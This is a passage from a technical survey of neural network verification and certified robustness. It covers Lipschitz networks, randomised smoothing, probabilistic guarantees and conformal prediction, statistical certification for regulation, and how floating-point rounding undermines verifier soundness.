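Attention is a bigger obstacle because its weights also depend on the input, so, like x², it has no global Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed substitutes that have one, but according to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those achieved for convolutional networks, the standard design for images.

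### Certified accuracy at a billion parameters

Until recently, most of these networks had no more than a few tens of millions of parameters, and larger ones brought little improvement. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled up to 2 billion. Their network uses no attention or convolutions. It combines information from different parts of an image by shifting some of the features to neighbouring positions, which preserves all distances. They also proved that, for a single channel and an image that wraps around at its edges, any convolution that preserves all distances is such a shift, possibly with the sign reversed.

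Training updates the orthogonal matrices directly. A shortcut in the update introduces small errors, so the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

The table shows their best results. ImageNet is a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and all radii are in the L2 norm.

| Images | Parameters | Radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
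|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The two ImageNet rows come from separate training runs. At radius 1, the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison certified 14.2%, though it had only 51 million parameters. The gain is much smaller at radius 36/255, where a network with 86 million parameters had already reached 40.7% using generated training images. The larger network used no generated images.

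These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible levels. An L2 distance of 36/255 allows one of those numbers to change by 36 levels, or all of them by about 0.65 levels each.

The figures are also not comparable with the L∞ results in the previous section. The corners of an L∞ ball of radius 2/255 are at an L2 distance of about 111/255 from its center, about three times the smallest radius in the table. The network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) certified 70.6% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 36/255, but its accuracy fell to 21.0% under attack at an L∞ radius of 8/255. Networks trained with L∞ bounds at that radius certified about 35% of images.

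### How close can two classes be?

Certified accuracy still falls well short of ordinary accuracy, and part of the gap could be unavoidable. Suppose two inputs with different correct labels are a distance d apart. Balls of radius greater than d/2 around the two inputs overlap, and no classifier can give both labels to an input in the overlap. So no method can certify both inputs as correct beyond a radius of d/2.

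With many inputs, the same conflict limits the accuracy of any classifier. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss*, record which balls overlap and find the best achievable accuracy with a linear program. For three equally likely images of different classes, and a classifier that can choose labels at random, the best guaranteed accuracy is 1/2 if each pair of balls overlaps but no point lies in all three, and 1/3 if all three share a point.

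In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close images of different classes come to each other, to see whether the limit applies to real images. The smallest L∞ distance in the CIFAR-10 training set was 0.212, so the limit is half that distance, 0.106, which is above the usual maximum perturbation of 0.031. For photographs of house numbers, the smallest distance was 0.094 after the researchers set aside a mislabelled duplicate and a very noisy image. The resulting limit of 0.047 is also above 0.031.

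They also proved that a robust and accurate classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. For two classes A and B at least 2r apart, it uses the score

f(x) = (distance from x to B − distance from x to A)/(2r)

The function f is at least 1 on A and at most −1 on B. Each distance changes by at most as much as x moves, so 1/r is a Lipschitz constant of f. Moving a point of A or B by less than r therefore can't change the sign of f.

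The formula requires knowing every possible member of A and B. With only the training images, it gives a classifier that labels each new image according to the most similar stored one, and this may mislabel a photograph of a dog that is closer to a stored cat. The proof therefore shows that a good classifier exists, but doesn't give a way to learn it.

### A limit from ambiguous images

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue for a stricter limit. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve, given that some inputs could belong to more than one class. Their example is a photograph that looks like a cat but may show the back of a dog. The argument runs roughly as follows:

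1. Robustness requires every point within ε of an image to have that image's label.
2. Spreading each label over a ball in this way blurs the classes.
3. Blurring can't reduce the overlap between classes, so the Bayes error stays the same or rises.
4. Inputs within ε of a point with an uncertain label can't be robust either, so they count as further errors.

Zhang and Sun estimated how the images of each class are distributed in CIFAR-10 and calculated that no classifier could exceed a certified accuracy of 67.49% at an L∞ radius of 2/255. The best result they knew of was 62.84%. They argued that the classes are not well separated, because photographs lose information and people who relabelled CIFAR-10 images disagreed about more than a third of them.

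Ambiguous images do limit robust accuracy, but 67.49% is not a reliable estimate of that limit. The formula can give too low a limit even in a simple case. Suppose the only inputs are −1, with label A, and 1, with label B, and ε is 0.7. A classifier that splits at 0 is correct everywhere within 0.7 of each input, so its robust accuracy is 100%. The formula gives a limit of about 93%, because it averages over perturbed inputs and requires those to be robust as well. For example, it counts −0.35 as an error because that point is within 0.7 of perturbed inputs labelled B. The CIFAR-10 figure also depends on an estimated distribution, which spreads each image into a smooth bump and can make separate classes overlap.

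A later result appears to exceed the limit. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) certified 70.7% of 512 CIFAR-10 test images at an L2 radius of 0.5. These certificates also cover the L∞ ball of radius 2/255, whose corners are at an L2 distance of only 0.435 from its center. However, with only 512 images, a true rate of 67.49% would still produce a result of at least 70.7% about 6% of the time. The certificates also rely on random sampling, so they hold with high probability rather than certainty.

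The competition organisers' larger experiments don't settle the matter either, because their best CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 has enough unsolved queries that its true result could be on either side of the supposed limit.

### A shortage of data

Networks fall far short even where labels don't conflict. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) calculated that overlapping balls impose no loss on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 1. An adversarially trained network reached almost zero loss on attacked training images at that radius, but it correctly classified only slightly more than 50% of attacked test images.

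Prach and Lampert (2024) proved in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that this can happen because robust learning sometimes needs far more data. In their construction, each input has many large features that are randomly 1 or −1, and one tiny feature. An arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination of the large features, and the sign of the tiny feature always matches the label. A classifier that uses the tiny feature is always right, but a small perturbation can erase that feature. A robust classifier has to learn the rule from the large features. With 20 of them there are more than a million combinations, and knowing the label of one doesn't help predict the others.

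Real images are less extreme, but Prach and Lampert found something similar in CIFAR-10. Some directions in the data account for very little of the variation between images, so a small perturbation can overwhelm them. Yet a network given only these directions can still classify the images well. Networks with ordinary training can use these cues, but robust networks can't.

More training data does increase the share of images that can be certified. Adding generated images to the training set raised that share from 73.2% to 79.2% for Hu and colleagues' 256-million-parameter network, tested on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 36/255. Brau and colleagues estimate that each doubling of the training set adds about 5 percentage points, so gaining ten points would take four times as many images.

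## Guarantees when the noise is random

So far, every guarantee has covered all disturbances up to a stated size, including ones that only an attacker would choose. Nobody chooses sensor noise, so for some systems it may be enough that failures are rare. This is a different kind of claim:

- Worst-case guarantee: no allowed disturbance breaks the requirement.
- Probabilistic guarantee: a random disturbance breaks the requirement with probability at most p.

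Suppose the requirement in the running example is y ≤ 1.99, and every point of the input square is equally likely. The output exceeds 1.99 only in a strip along the edge where x1 = 1, and this strip covers about 0.25% of the square. The probabilistic guarantee therefore holds with p = 1%, but the worst-case guarantee fails because y = 2 at (1, 0). A tester who tried 100 random inputs would have a 78% chance of seeing no failure.

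A small p offers little protection if an attacker chooses the input, as the digit experiment by Szegedy and colleagues showed.

### Randomised smoothing

Random noise can also help prove a worst-case guarantee if the people running the network add it themselves. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier, called the base classifier. They add Gaussian noise to the input, changing each number by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often across all such noisy copies.

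A small change to the input barely changes which noisy copies are likely, so the vote can't shift quickly. With two classes, the limit follows in four steps:

1. Suppose the base classifier gives label A to a share p of the noisy copies, with p above 1/2. An attacker then moves the input by a distance r.
2. Of all base classifiers with this share, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move.
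3. For that classifier, only the noise along the direction of the move matters, and it follows an ordinary bell curve. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The boundary must then be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the input.
4. The move brings the boundary closer by r, so the share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This is above 1/2 as long as r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

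The certified radius is therefore σΦ⁻¹(p). It equals σ if 84% of the copies get label A, and 2σ if 97.7% do. The same radius is valid with more than two classes, because the other labels share the remaining 1 − p of the copies. With two classes, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the classifier in step 2 changes its answer just beyond this radius.

The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it works for networks of any size or design. But the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may be as fragile as before, so to get the guarantee, users have to run the vote on noisy copies of each input.

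### What 100,000 samples can prove

For a large network, p is too hard to compute exactly. Cohen and colleagues ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies of the input and calculated a lower bound on p that is correct with 99.9% confidence.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and all 100,000 copies get the same label. If p were below 0.001^(1/100,000), which is about 0.99993, the chance of a unanimous vote would be less than 0.1%. We can therefore take p to be at least 0.99993. Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 3.81, or about 1.9. No network can get a larger certified radius at the same sample size and noise level, even one that gives every input the same label and is therefore robust at any distance. Certifying a radius of 2.0 would require about 220,000 copies, and 2.5 would require about 24 million.

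More noise raises this ceiling but makes images harder to recognise. The table shows the best results from 2019 on 500 ImageNet photographs, with radii in the L2 norm:

| Radius | σ | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

At radius 1, the 2-billion-parameter Lipschitz network from 2026 certified only 22.4%. Its certificates, however, are certain in real arithmetic, while each smoothing certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Hu and colleagues argue that this makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. But the chance of error comes from the verifier's random draws, which an attacker normally can't control, and reducing it takes fairly little computation. When the vote is unanimous, doubling the number of copies cuts it from 0.1% to one in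 a million at the same radius.

Their other objection, the running time, is harder to answer. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Predicting a label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the vote was too close to decide the label for 12% of the images. With 10,000 copies, that share fell to 1%.

The base classifier must also recognise noisy images, which ordinary training doesn't teach it to do. One solution is to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. According to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, achieve state-of-the-art results at this without further training.

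*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher figures on CIFAR-10 in the L1 norm. With uniform noise, certified accuracy falls from 86.1% at radius 0.5 to 81.0% at radius 3, while the best conventional method in the comparison falls from 69.8% to 29.2%. The new method calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network. This makes certification nearly ten times faster, but the certificates also depend on the approximation's accuracy.

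### The weakness in high dimensions

Gaussian smoothing gives a much weaker guarantee when the limit on an attacker's changes applies to each pixel separately, as in the L∞ norm. Changing each of d numbers by ε gives a total change of L2 length ε√d, so an L2 radius of R covers an L∞ radius of only R/√d. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, whose square root is about 388. An L2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers a change of about 0.0013 in every number, or a third of the step between adjacent levels on a 256-level brightness scale.

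*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that the L∞ radius still shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d for a broad class of noise that is independent and identically distributed across the input numbers. The proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of those numbers. Independent noise partly cancels out, so it typically changes the sum by only about σ√d. An attacker who adds ε to every number changes the sum by εd, so an ε of around σ/√d is enough to change the answer. For noise that is uniform within a fixed range, the limit on the radius shrinks faster, as 1/d.

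Noise that isn't independent has the same problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that any noise that gives L∞ robustness for every base classifier must have a variance in 99% of the pixels that grows in proportion to d, so in a large enough image the noise hides the picture. These results limit only certificates that must hold for every base classifier, so a method that uses more information about a particular network could still do better.

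It is less clear whether high dimensions also weaken L2 guarantees. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) points out that Gaussian noise moves an input by about σ√d, while the certified radius is at best about 4σ. For the photograph above with σ = 0.5, the noise moves the input by about 194, and the radius is at most about 2. Cohen and colleagues, however, argue that larger images tolerate more noise before their content disappears, so σ can grow with resolution.

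*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a proved upper limit on the certified L2 radius, which includes the factor 5/√d, and concludes that the radius shrinks as the dimension d grows. However, the limit is this factor multiplied by the radius of a ball that contains most of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius is about σ√d, so the limit is roughly 5σ in any dimension.

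### Median smoothing for continuous outputs

If the output is a quantity, such as a steering angle, there are no labels to vote on. We could average the outputs for the noisy copies instead, but *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains that the guarantee for an average is weak because a few extreme outputs can move it a long way. Suppose the output lies between 0 and 1,000, its average is 500, σ = 0.25, and an attacker can move the input by 0.36. The bound then guarantees only that the average stays between 75 and 925, even if almost every noisy copy gave exactly 500.

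Chiang and colleagues used the median instead, which is the middle value when the outputs are in order. They bounded it by turning the output into a yes-or-no question, so that the argument for labels applies:

1. Choose a threshold t that is above 92.5% of the noisy outputs.
2. Treat "below t" as a label with p = 0.925. Its certified radius is 0.25 × 1.44 = 0.36.
3. If the attacker moves the input by less than 0.36, at least half of the outputs are therefore still below t, so the median can't rise above t.

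The same argument gives a lower limit at the 7.5th percentile. For any ε, the median stays between the percentiles Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) of the original noisy outputs. The guarantee is tight if these outputs are close together, and it holds even if the network's range is unbounded.

In the running example, suppose the input is (0.5, −0.25) and σ = 0.05. The noise almost never switches off a hidden unit, so y = 2·x1 for nearly every copy, and the outputs form a bell curve around 1 with standard deviation 0.1. For ε = 0.05, the two percentiles are the 16th and the 84th, so the median stays between about 0.9 and 1.1. A Lipschitz constant of 2 gives the same range, but the smoothing method can be used without knowing the slope.

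Results on a large network were much less precise. Chiang and colleagues smoothed YOLOv3, a network that draws labelled boxes around objects in photographs. They certified a box if, for any change to the photograph with an L2 length below 0.36, its label stayed the same and its overlap with the true box covered more than half of the two boxes' combined area. The network's average precision, a standard score that falls with both missed objects and false detections, was 48.7% before smoothing and 32.0% after. The certified score was only 4.2%. This probably underestimates the smoothed detector's robustness, because an attack reduced the share of objects it found by only 1.1%, although a stronger attack might have done more damage. The method also required 2,000 times as much computation for each evaluation.

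### Bounding the probability of failure

If the disturbance really is random, we can bound the probability of failure directly. One way is to split the input region, as *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) does. Parts where the requirement provably holds contribute nothing to the probability, and parts where it provably fails contribute their full share. For y ≤ 1.99 in the running example:

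- The requirement holds wherever x1 ≤ 0.99, which leaves 0.5% of the square.
- It fails wherever x1 is above 0.995 and x2 is between −0.995 and 0.995, because both hidden units are on and y = 2·x1. This is 0.249% of the square.

The failure probability is therefore between 0.249% and 0.5%, and further splitting narrows the range. The method uses no sampling, so the bounds are certain if the input distribution is right.

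The number of parts can grow exponentially, as it does in ordinary branch and bound. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that a method of this kind, Exact Count, took hours on the ACAS Xu networks and repeatedly reached the 24-hour time limit on slightly larger ones.

These methods also need a precise input distribution, which engineers rarely have. A probability box instead sets upper and lower limits on the distribution. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) builds on an earlier method that uses these boxes to compute guaranteed probability bounds for ReLU networks. The earlier method's bounds tend to be too loose.

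With sampling, the tester only has to run the network on independent inputs drawn from the distribution expected in use, not analyse it. *SAVER* (2024) presents a tool that uses such samples to decide, at a confidence level the user chooses, whether the output is likely enough to lie in a given set. If it isn't, the tool calculates how much larger the set would have to be.

Showing that failures are rare takes very large samples. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is 5% when q is about 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials, and below one in a billion about three billion. A single failure among them would increase the number needed to about 4.7 billion. The same limit applies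 to unanimous votes in randomised smoothing, which is why the certified radius grows so slowly with the number of copies.

### Conformal prediction in NNV and n2v

A tester may want a set that contains nearly all outputs, which a verifier can then compare with the requirement. Conformal prediction constructs such a set from samples:

1. Choose a probability distribution over the allowed inputs, draw m inputs from it and run the network on them. These are the calibration inputs.
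2. Give each output a score, such as its distance from a central value.
3. Sort the scores and choose a high one as the cutoff.
4. Form the set of all outputs whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

The score of a new input from the same distribution is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 scores. If the cutoff is the kth-lowest calibration score, the new output falls in the set with probability at least k/(m + 1). This probability is an average over all possible calibration samples, so the set built from a particular sample can have lower coverage.

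The verification tool NNV therefore gives two percentages. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on TinyYOLO, an object detector, using 9,230 calibration inputs for each property. With at least 99.9% confidence in the calibration sample, a new output falls in the set with probability at least 99.9%. The formula requires 9,230 inputs for these percentages if the cutoff is the second-highest score. NNV verified all three properties in about two minutes each.

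For a network with many outputs, a simple box around a central value is too loose. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) first form the smallest convex shape that contains the network's outputs on a separate sample. They then use the calibration inputs to decide how much to enlarge the shape. One of their networks has 14.8 million parameters and labels every pixel of a 512 by 512 lung X-ray. With 8,000 calibration inputs, they obtained 99.9% coverage at 99.7% confidence in an average of 5.6 minutes.

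The score covers all the outputs at once, so a single guarantee applies to all 262,144 pixels. Randomised smoothing must certify each pixel separately, and the chances of error add up. Conformal prediction also applies to the original network, with no added noise. But VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, part of NNV's documentation, states that smoothing covers the worst input in the region, while conformal prediction requires a distribution over the inputs. Conformal prediction must also be recalibrated for each test point.

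Tumlin and colleagues state that the set may leave out the outputs of some inputs. In the running example, a set with 99% coverage could end near 1.96. NNV's usual check would then report that y ≤ 1.99 holds, although (1, 0) is a counterexample. That result would be valid only as a claim about random inputs from the chosen distribution, not as a worst-case guarantee.

The same research group at Vanderbilt University developed n2v, a Python successor to NNV that also offers conformal prediction. For the 2026 competition, NNV's developers told Ladner and colleagues that this mode handles larger networks but gives "only probabilistic guarantees". The competition scores these guarantees the same way as deterministic ones.

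### Statistical certificates for regulation

Levy and Perl propose basing AI risk regulation on failure rates estimated by sampling. They argue that the EU AI Act and similar frameworks require systems to be acceptably safe without specifying a numerical limit or a way to measure compliance. Under their proposal, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances to test. Testers then estimate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes if this bound is within the limit.

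The tests use a method called RoMA, which works as follows:

1. Apply many random disturbances to one input and run the network on each.
2. Record the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these values follow a bell curve, and rescale them if they don't.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate the probability that a wrong label's confidence exceeds a set threshold.

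An extension called gRoMA averages the results over many inputs from one category, then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error in the average.

The two-stage structure has two advantages. The authority has to decide openly how much risk is acceptable, which is a political question that can't be settled by testing. Independent testers can also repeat the measurement without access to the network's weights, so a developer couldn't simply certify its own product.

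The measurement is much less convincing at Levy and Perl's example limit of one failure in a billion hours for an automatic braking system. They suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance. For a margin of error of one in a billion at 99% confidence, it requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs, which would take 73 years to test at a billion inputs per second. The bound for trials without failures requires far fewer, but still 4.6 billion at the same confidence level. Both calculations also use failure rates per trial rather than per hour, and a camera that takes 30 pictures per second produces 108,000 in an hour.

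RoMA needs fewer samples because it assumes a bell curve and extrapolates. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to a point six standard deviations from the centre, where a practical sample contains no data. If one disturbance in a million triggers completely different behaviour, a sample of 1,000 would miss it 99.9% of the time, and the sampled values could still fit a bell curve. RoMA could then calculate a failure rate below one in a billion when the true rate is one in a million.

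The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from failures much more common than one in a billion. Levy and Perl report that its estimates for the ACAS Xu networks took under 16 minutes and differed from the exact probabilities by less than 1%. In tests of language models with random typing errors, the values often failed the bell-curve check, but two robustness estimates of around 94% were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. An error of 0.17 percentage points matters little when the failure rate is 6%, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

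When the values don't fit a bell curve, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of disturbances until the values fit, and marking the rest of the range as uncertified. This could leave out the conditions in which the network behaves most erratically. They also acknowledge that the braking example has no measured data, that the tools have had little use in industry, and that the certificate covers random faults but not deliberate attacks.

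The proposal is more practical when the limit on failures is less strict. To show that failures occur in fewer than one in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. The tester doesn't have to assume a bell curve. Meeting that limit could be enough for a system whose individual errors cause little harm, provided the test inputs resemble those it receives in use.

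## When the network that runs differs from the network that was verified

Testers who sample a network run the deployed version, so their results include the effects of rounding on the computer they use. Most of the proofs in earlier sections are about the network computed in real arithmetic, without rounding. According to Murray, the verifiers α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV all assume exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations. A proof about the real-arithmetic network may not hold for the deployed one, even if the two are very similar.

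### Rounding and the order of additions

Most networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which stores a number as a whole number of up to 24 binary digits times a power of 2. The gap between neighbouring stored numbers therefore grows with their size. It is 2⁻²⁴ just below 1, 2⁻²³ between 1 and 2, and 2⁻²² between 2 and 4. Under IEEE 754, the standard for this arithmetic, the computer normally rounds the exact result of each addition to the nearest number it can store, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum.

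To see this in the running example, suppose the network outputs y − 2, so that the requirement y ≤ 2 becomes "the output is at most 0". Take x1 = 1 and x2 = 5·2⁻²⁶, which is about 0.00000007. The true output is 0. In 32-bit arithmetic:

- x1 + x2 rounds up, so h1 = 1 + 2⁻²³.
- x1 − x2 also rounds up, so h2 = 1 − 2⁻²⁴.
- If the computer adds first, h1 + h2 = 2 + 2⁻²⁴ rounds to 2, and subtracting 2 gives 0.
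- If it subtracts first, h1 − 2 is exactly −1 + 2⁻²³, and adding h2 gives 2⁻²⁴.

The last result, about 0.00000006, breaks the requirement. The proof by cases that y ≤ 2 is still correct, but it is about a function that this computer doesn't compute.

An engineer may not know the order in which the computer does its arithmetic. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX network files don't specify it. Parallel hardware splits long sums into parts, so the order can vary from run to run. Some software chooses between several algorithms for the same convolution depending on the workload, or merges neighbouring layers to save time. Different software libraries also round standard functions such as the exponential differently.

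### Theoretical and practical soundness

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity use these differences to distinguish two standards for verifiers. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output in real arithmetic, even though the verifier computes with rounding. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce, under any order of operations its software and hardware might use.

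Interval arithmetic can achieve theoretical soundness by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but this isn't always enough for practical soundness, even for a plain sum. For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits and adds 1,000, 3, 3 and 4. A verifier that adds the small numbers first gets 10 and then 1,010 without rounding, so its interval contains only 1,010. A deployed network that starts from 1,000 rounds back to 1,000 after each addition. Its output of 1,000 is outside the verifier's interval, even though that interval contains the exact sum.

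Szász and colleagues proved several results about such sums:

- If the network always adds in one known order, and the verifier's intervals follow that order in the same number format, the intervals contain the network's output.
- If the network may use any order, there are inputs and orders for which the verifier's interval misses a possible output.
- A verifier can get a safe lower bound by following the order that gives the smallest result. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, doesn't always find that order.
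- The first two results also hold for the rounded zonotopes that verifiers use. On a plain sum, linear-bound methods such as DeepPoly and CROWN reduce to intervals, so they have the same weakness.

They suspect that finding the extreme order is NP-hard in general, because a closely related ordering problem is. If so, a verifier that must cover every order exactly has to solve a hard search problem even without perturbations.

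They then tested eight verifiers on digit classifiers whose behaviour depends on the number format or the order of operations. One of these networks classified 0.11% of test images correctly when a graphics processor handled them one at a time, and 98.11% when the same processor and software handled them ten at a time. None of the eight verifiers was practically sound. All of them caught the problem in one order-sensitive network and four caught it in another, but none caught it in the hardest order-sensitive network or in a network whose behaviour changed with the number format.

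The two tests that every verifier failed are demanding. The hardest order-sensitive network behaved normally in all eight computing environments the researchers tried, so the outputs the verifiers missed are possible, but nobody observed them. The format test required each verifier to cover a format other than the one it was using, and an engineer could rule out other formats by fixing one. The failures matter most for someone who receives a network from a supplier they don't trust, because the researchers designed these networks to mislead verifiers, which ordinary training doesn't aim to do.

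### False certificates from a verified certifier

The bounds used in Lipschitz certification usually overstate how fast a network's output can change, and this slack could absorb small rounding errors. Murray tested this idea on a program from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025). Its developers proved the program correct with Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. The program calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own, but its guarantee assumes that the network computes exactly too.

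Murray moved test images across the boundary between two labels, then narrowed the gap by repeated halving until he had two nearly identical inputs with different labels. This produced 30 false certificates for each of three ordinary networks, which classify digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. In each case, the program certified an input at some radius, but the network running in 32-bit arithmetic gave a different label to another input within that radius.

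The radii were tiny, from about 4·10⁻⁸ to 2·10⁻⁶, and they shrank as the arithmetic became more precise. They ranged from about 4·10⁻⁴ to 9·10⁻³ in a 16-bit format, and from 10⁻¹⁶ to 5·10⁻¹⁵ in a 64-bit format.

Murray then used an automated attack to look for false certificates that a user might care about. It searched at the standard radii for these networks (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141), with both inputs restricted to images with the usual 256 brightness levels, and found none. Rounding errors could make a certificate false at these radii only if they exceeded the slack in the margin check, and in these networks they are far too small to do so for most images. The result suggests that rounding is a minor concern for ordinary 32-bit networks at these radii, though the attack could have missed a false certificate.

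An adversary who sets the weights can make rounding errors large enough to invalidate some certificates. Murray modified the three networks so that their rounding errors grew about a million times larger, while their Lipschitz constants stayed the same and their exact margins hardly changed. The modified digit network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. The attack refuted 24 of those certificates. It also refuted 204 certificates for the clothing network (2.5%) and 370 for the photograph network (7.9%). The true numbers may be higher, since the attack can miss violations.

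### A separate allowance for rounding

A larger Lipschitz constant wouldn't solve the problem, because rounding makes the output jump, and a constant large enough to cover such jumps would make every certified radius too small to be useful. In the running example with x1 = 1, h1 is 1 when x2 = 2⁻²⁴ and 1 + 2⁻²³ at the next larger value of x2 that 32 bits can store, so h1 changes 16 million times as much as x2.

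Murray instead keeps the real-arithmetic Lipschitz constant L and adds a separate limit on rounding. Let m be the margin the deployed network computes at the certified input. Let E₀ be a limit on the rounding error in the margin at that input, and E₁ a limit that holds at every input within ε of it. The argument has three steps:

1. At the certified input, the exact margin is at least m − E₀.
2. Moving the input by up to ε lowers the exact margin by at most L·ε.
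3. At the new input, the computed margin is at most E₁ below the exact one.

The label therefore can't change if m > L·ε + E₀ + E₁.

The method finds E₀ and E₁ by tracking the error through the network one layer at a time. Each layer can multiply the error it receives by roughly its matrix norm, and it adds rounding error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. In a sum of n products, the relative error of each product is at most about n·2⁻²⁴, whatever the order of the additions. The method also checks that no number grows too large for the format.

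Murray's theory deals with the ordering problem that Szász and colleagues raised, at least for the networks it covers. The verifier doesn't have to find the worst order if its allowance for rounding error covers every order. But the theory assumes that each operation rounds in the standard way, and Murray leaves merged operations and special-purpose hardware to future work.

The running example is small enough to do the same by hand. The first layer's two rounding errors add up to at most 2⁻²³, because |x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2| is at most 2. The two remaining additions, in either order, contribute at most 2⁻²³ each, so the computed value of y − 2 is within 0.0000004 of the exact value. The requirement y − 2 ≤ 0.000001 still holds under 32-bit rounding, while the requirement y − 2 ≤ 0 fails.

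The allowance costs some certified accuracy, because images with a small margin no longer pass. Murray measured the loss on six networks:

| Task | Radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | With rounding allowance | Allowance reduced by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
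| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

For the last column, the certifier also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used measurements from that run to replace some of the worst-case estimates. It took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-off calculation for each network.

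The network for 62 classes of characters has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network but lost less than one point, so the size of the network doesn't explain the loss on CIFAR-10. Rounding error grows with the size of the input numbers, whereas the Lipschitz term grows with ε. The length of a CIFAR-10 input vector is about 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times for the characters.

The new check rejected every false certificate from the earlier experiments, and it certified nothing on the networks with adversarial weights. It also certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, where its estimates of rounding error become too large. This is a serious limit because specialised AI hardware often uses 16 bits or fewer. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that implements it has no such proof.

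ERAN, the only other public tool Murray found for networks of this size, accounts for rounding inside its linear bounds. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy fell from 41.26% to 3.00% at 32 bits, even in a configuration that underestimates the rounding error. ERAN adds an allowance for rounding error at each product in its analysis, and these allowances compound with the network's depth and width.

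### Verifying the program itself

Another approach is to verify the code that runs. A program in a language such as C fixes the number format and the order of operations, although it may call library functions whose rounding C does not specify. Software verifiers, which are tools for finding bugs in ordinary programs, can model arithmetic bit by bit.

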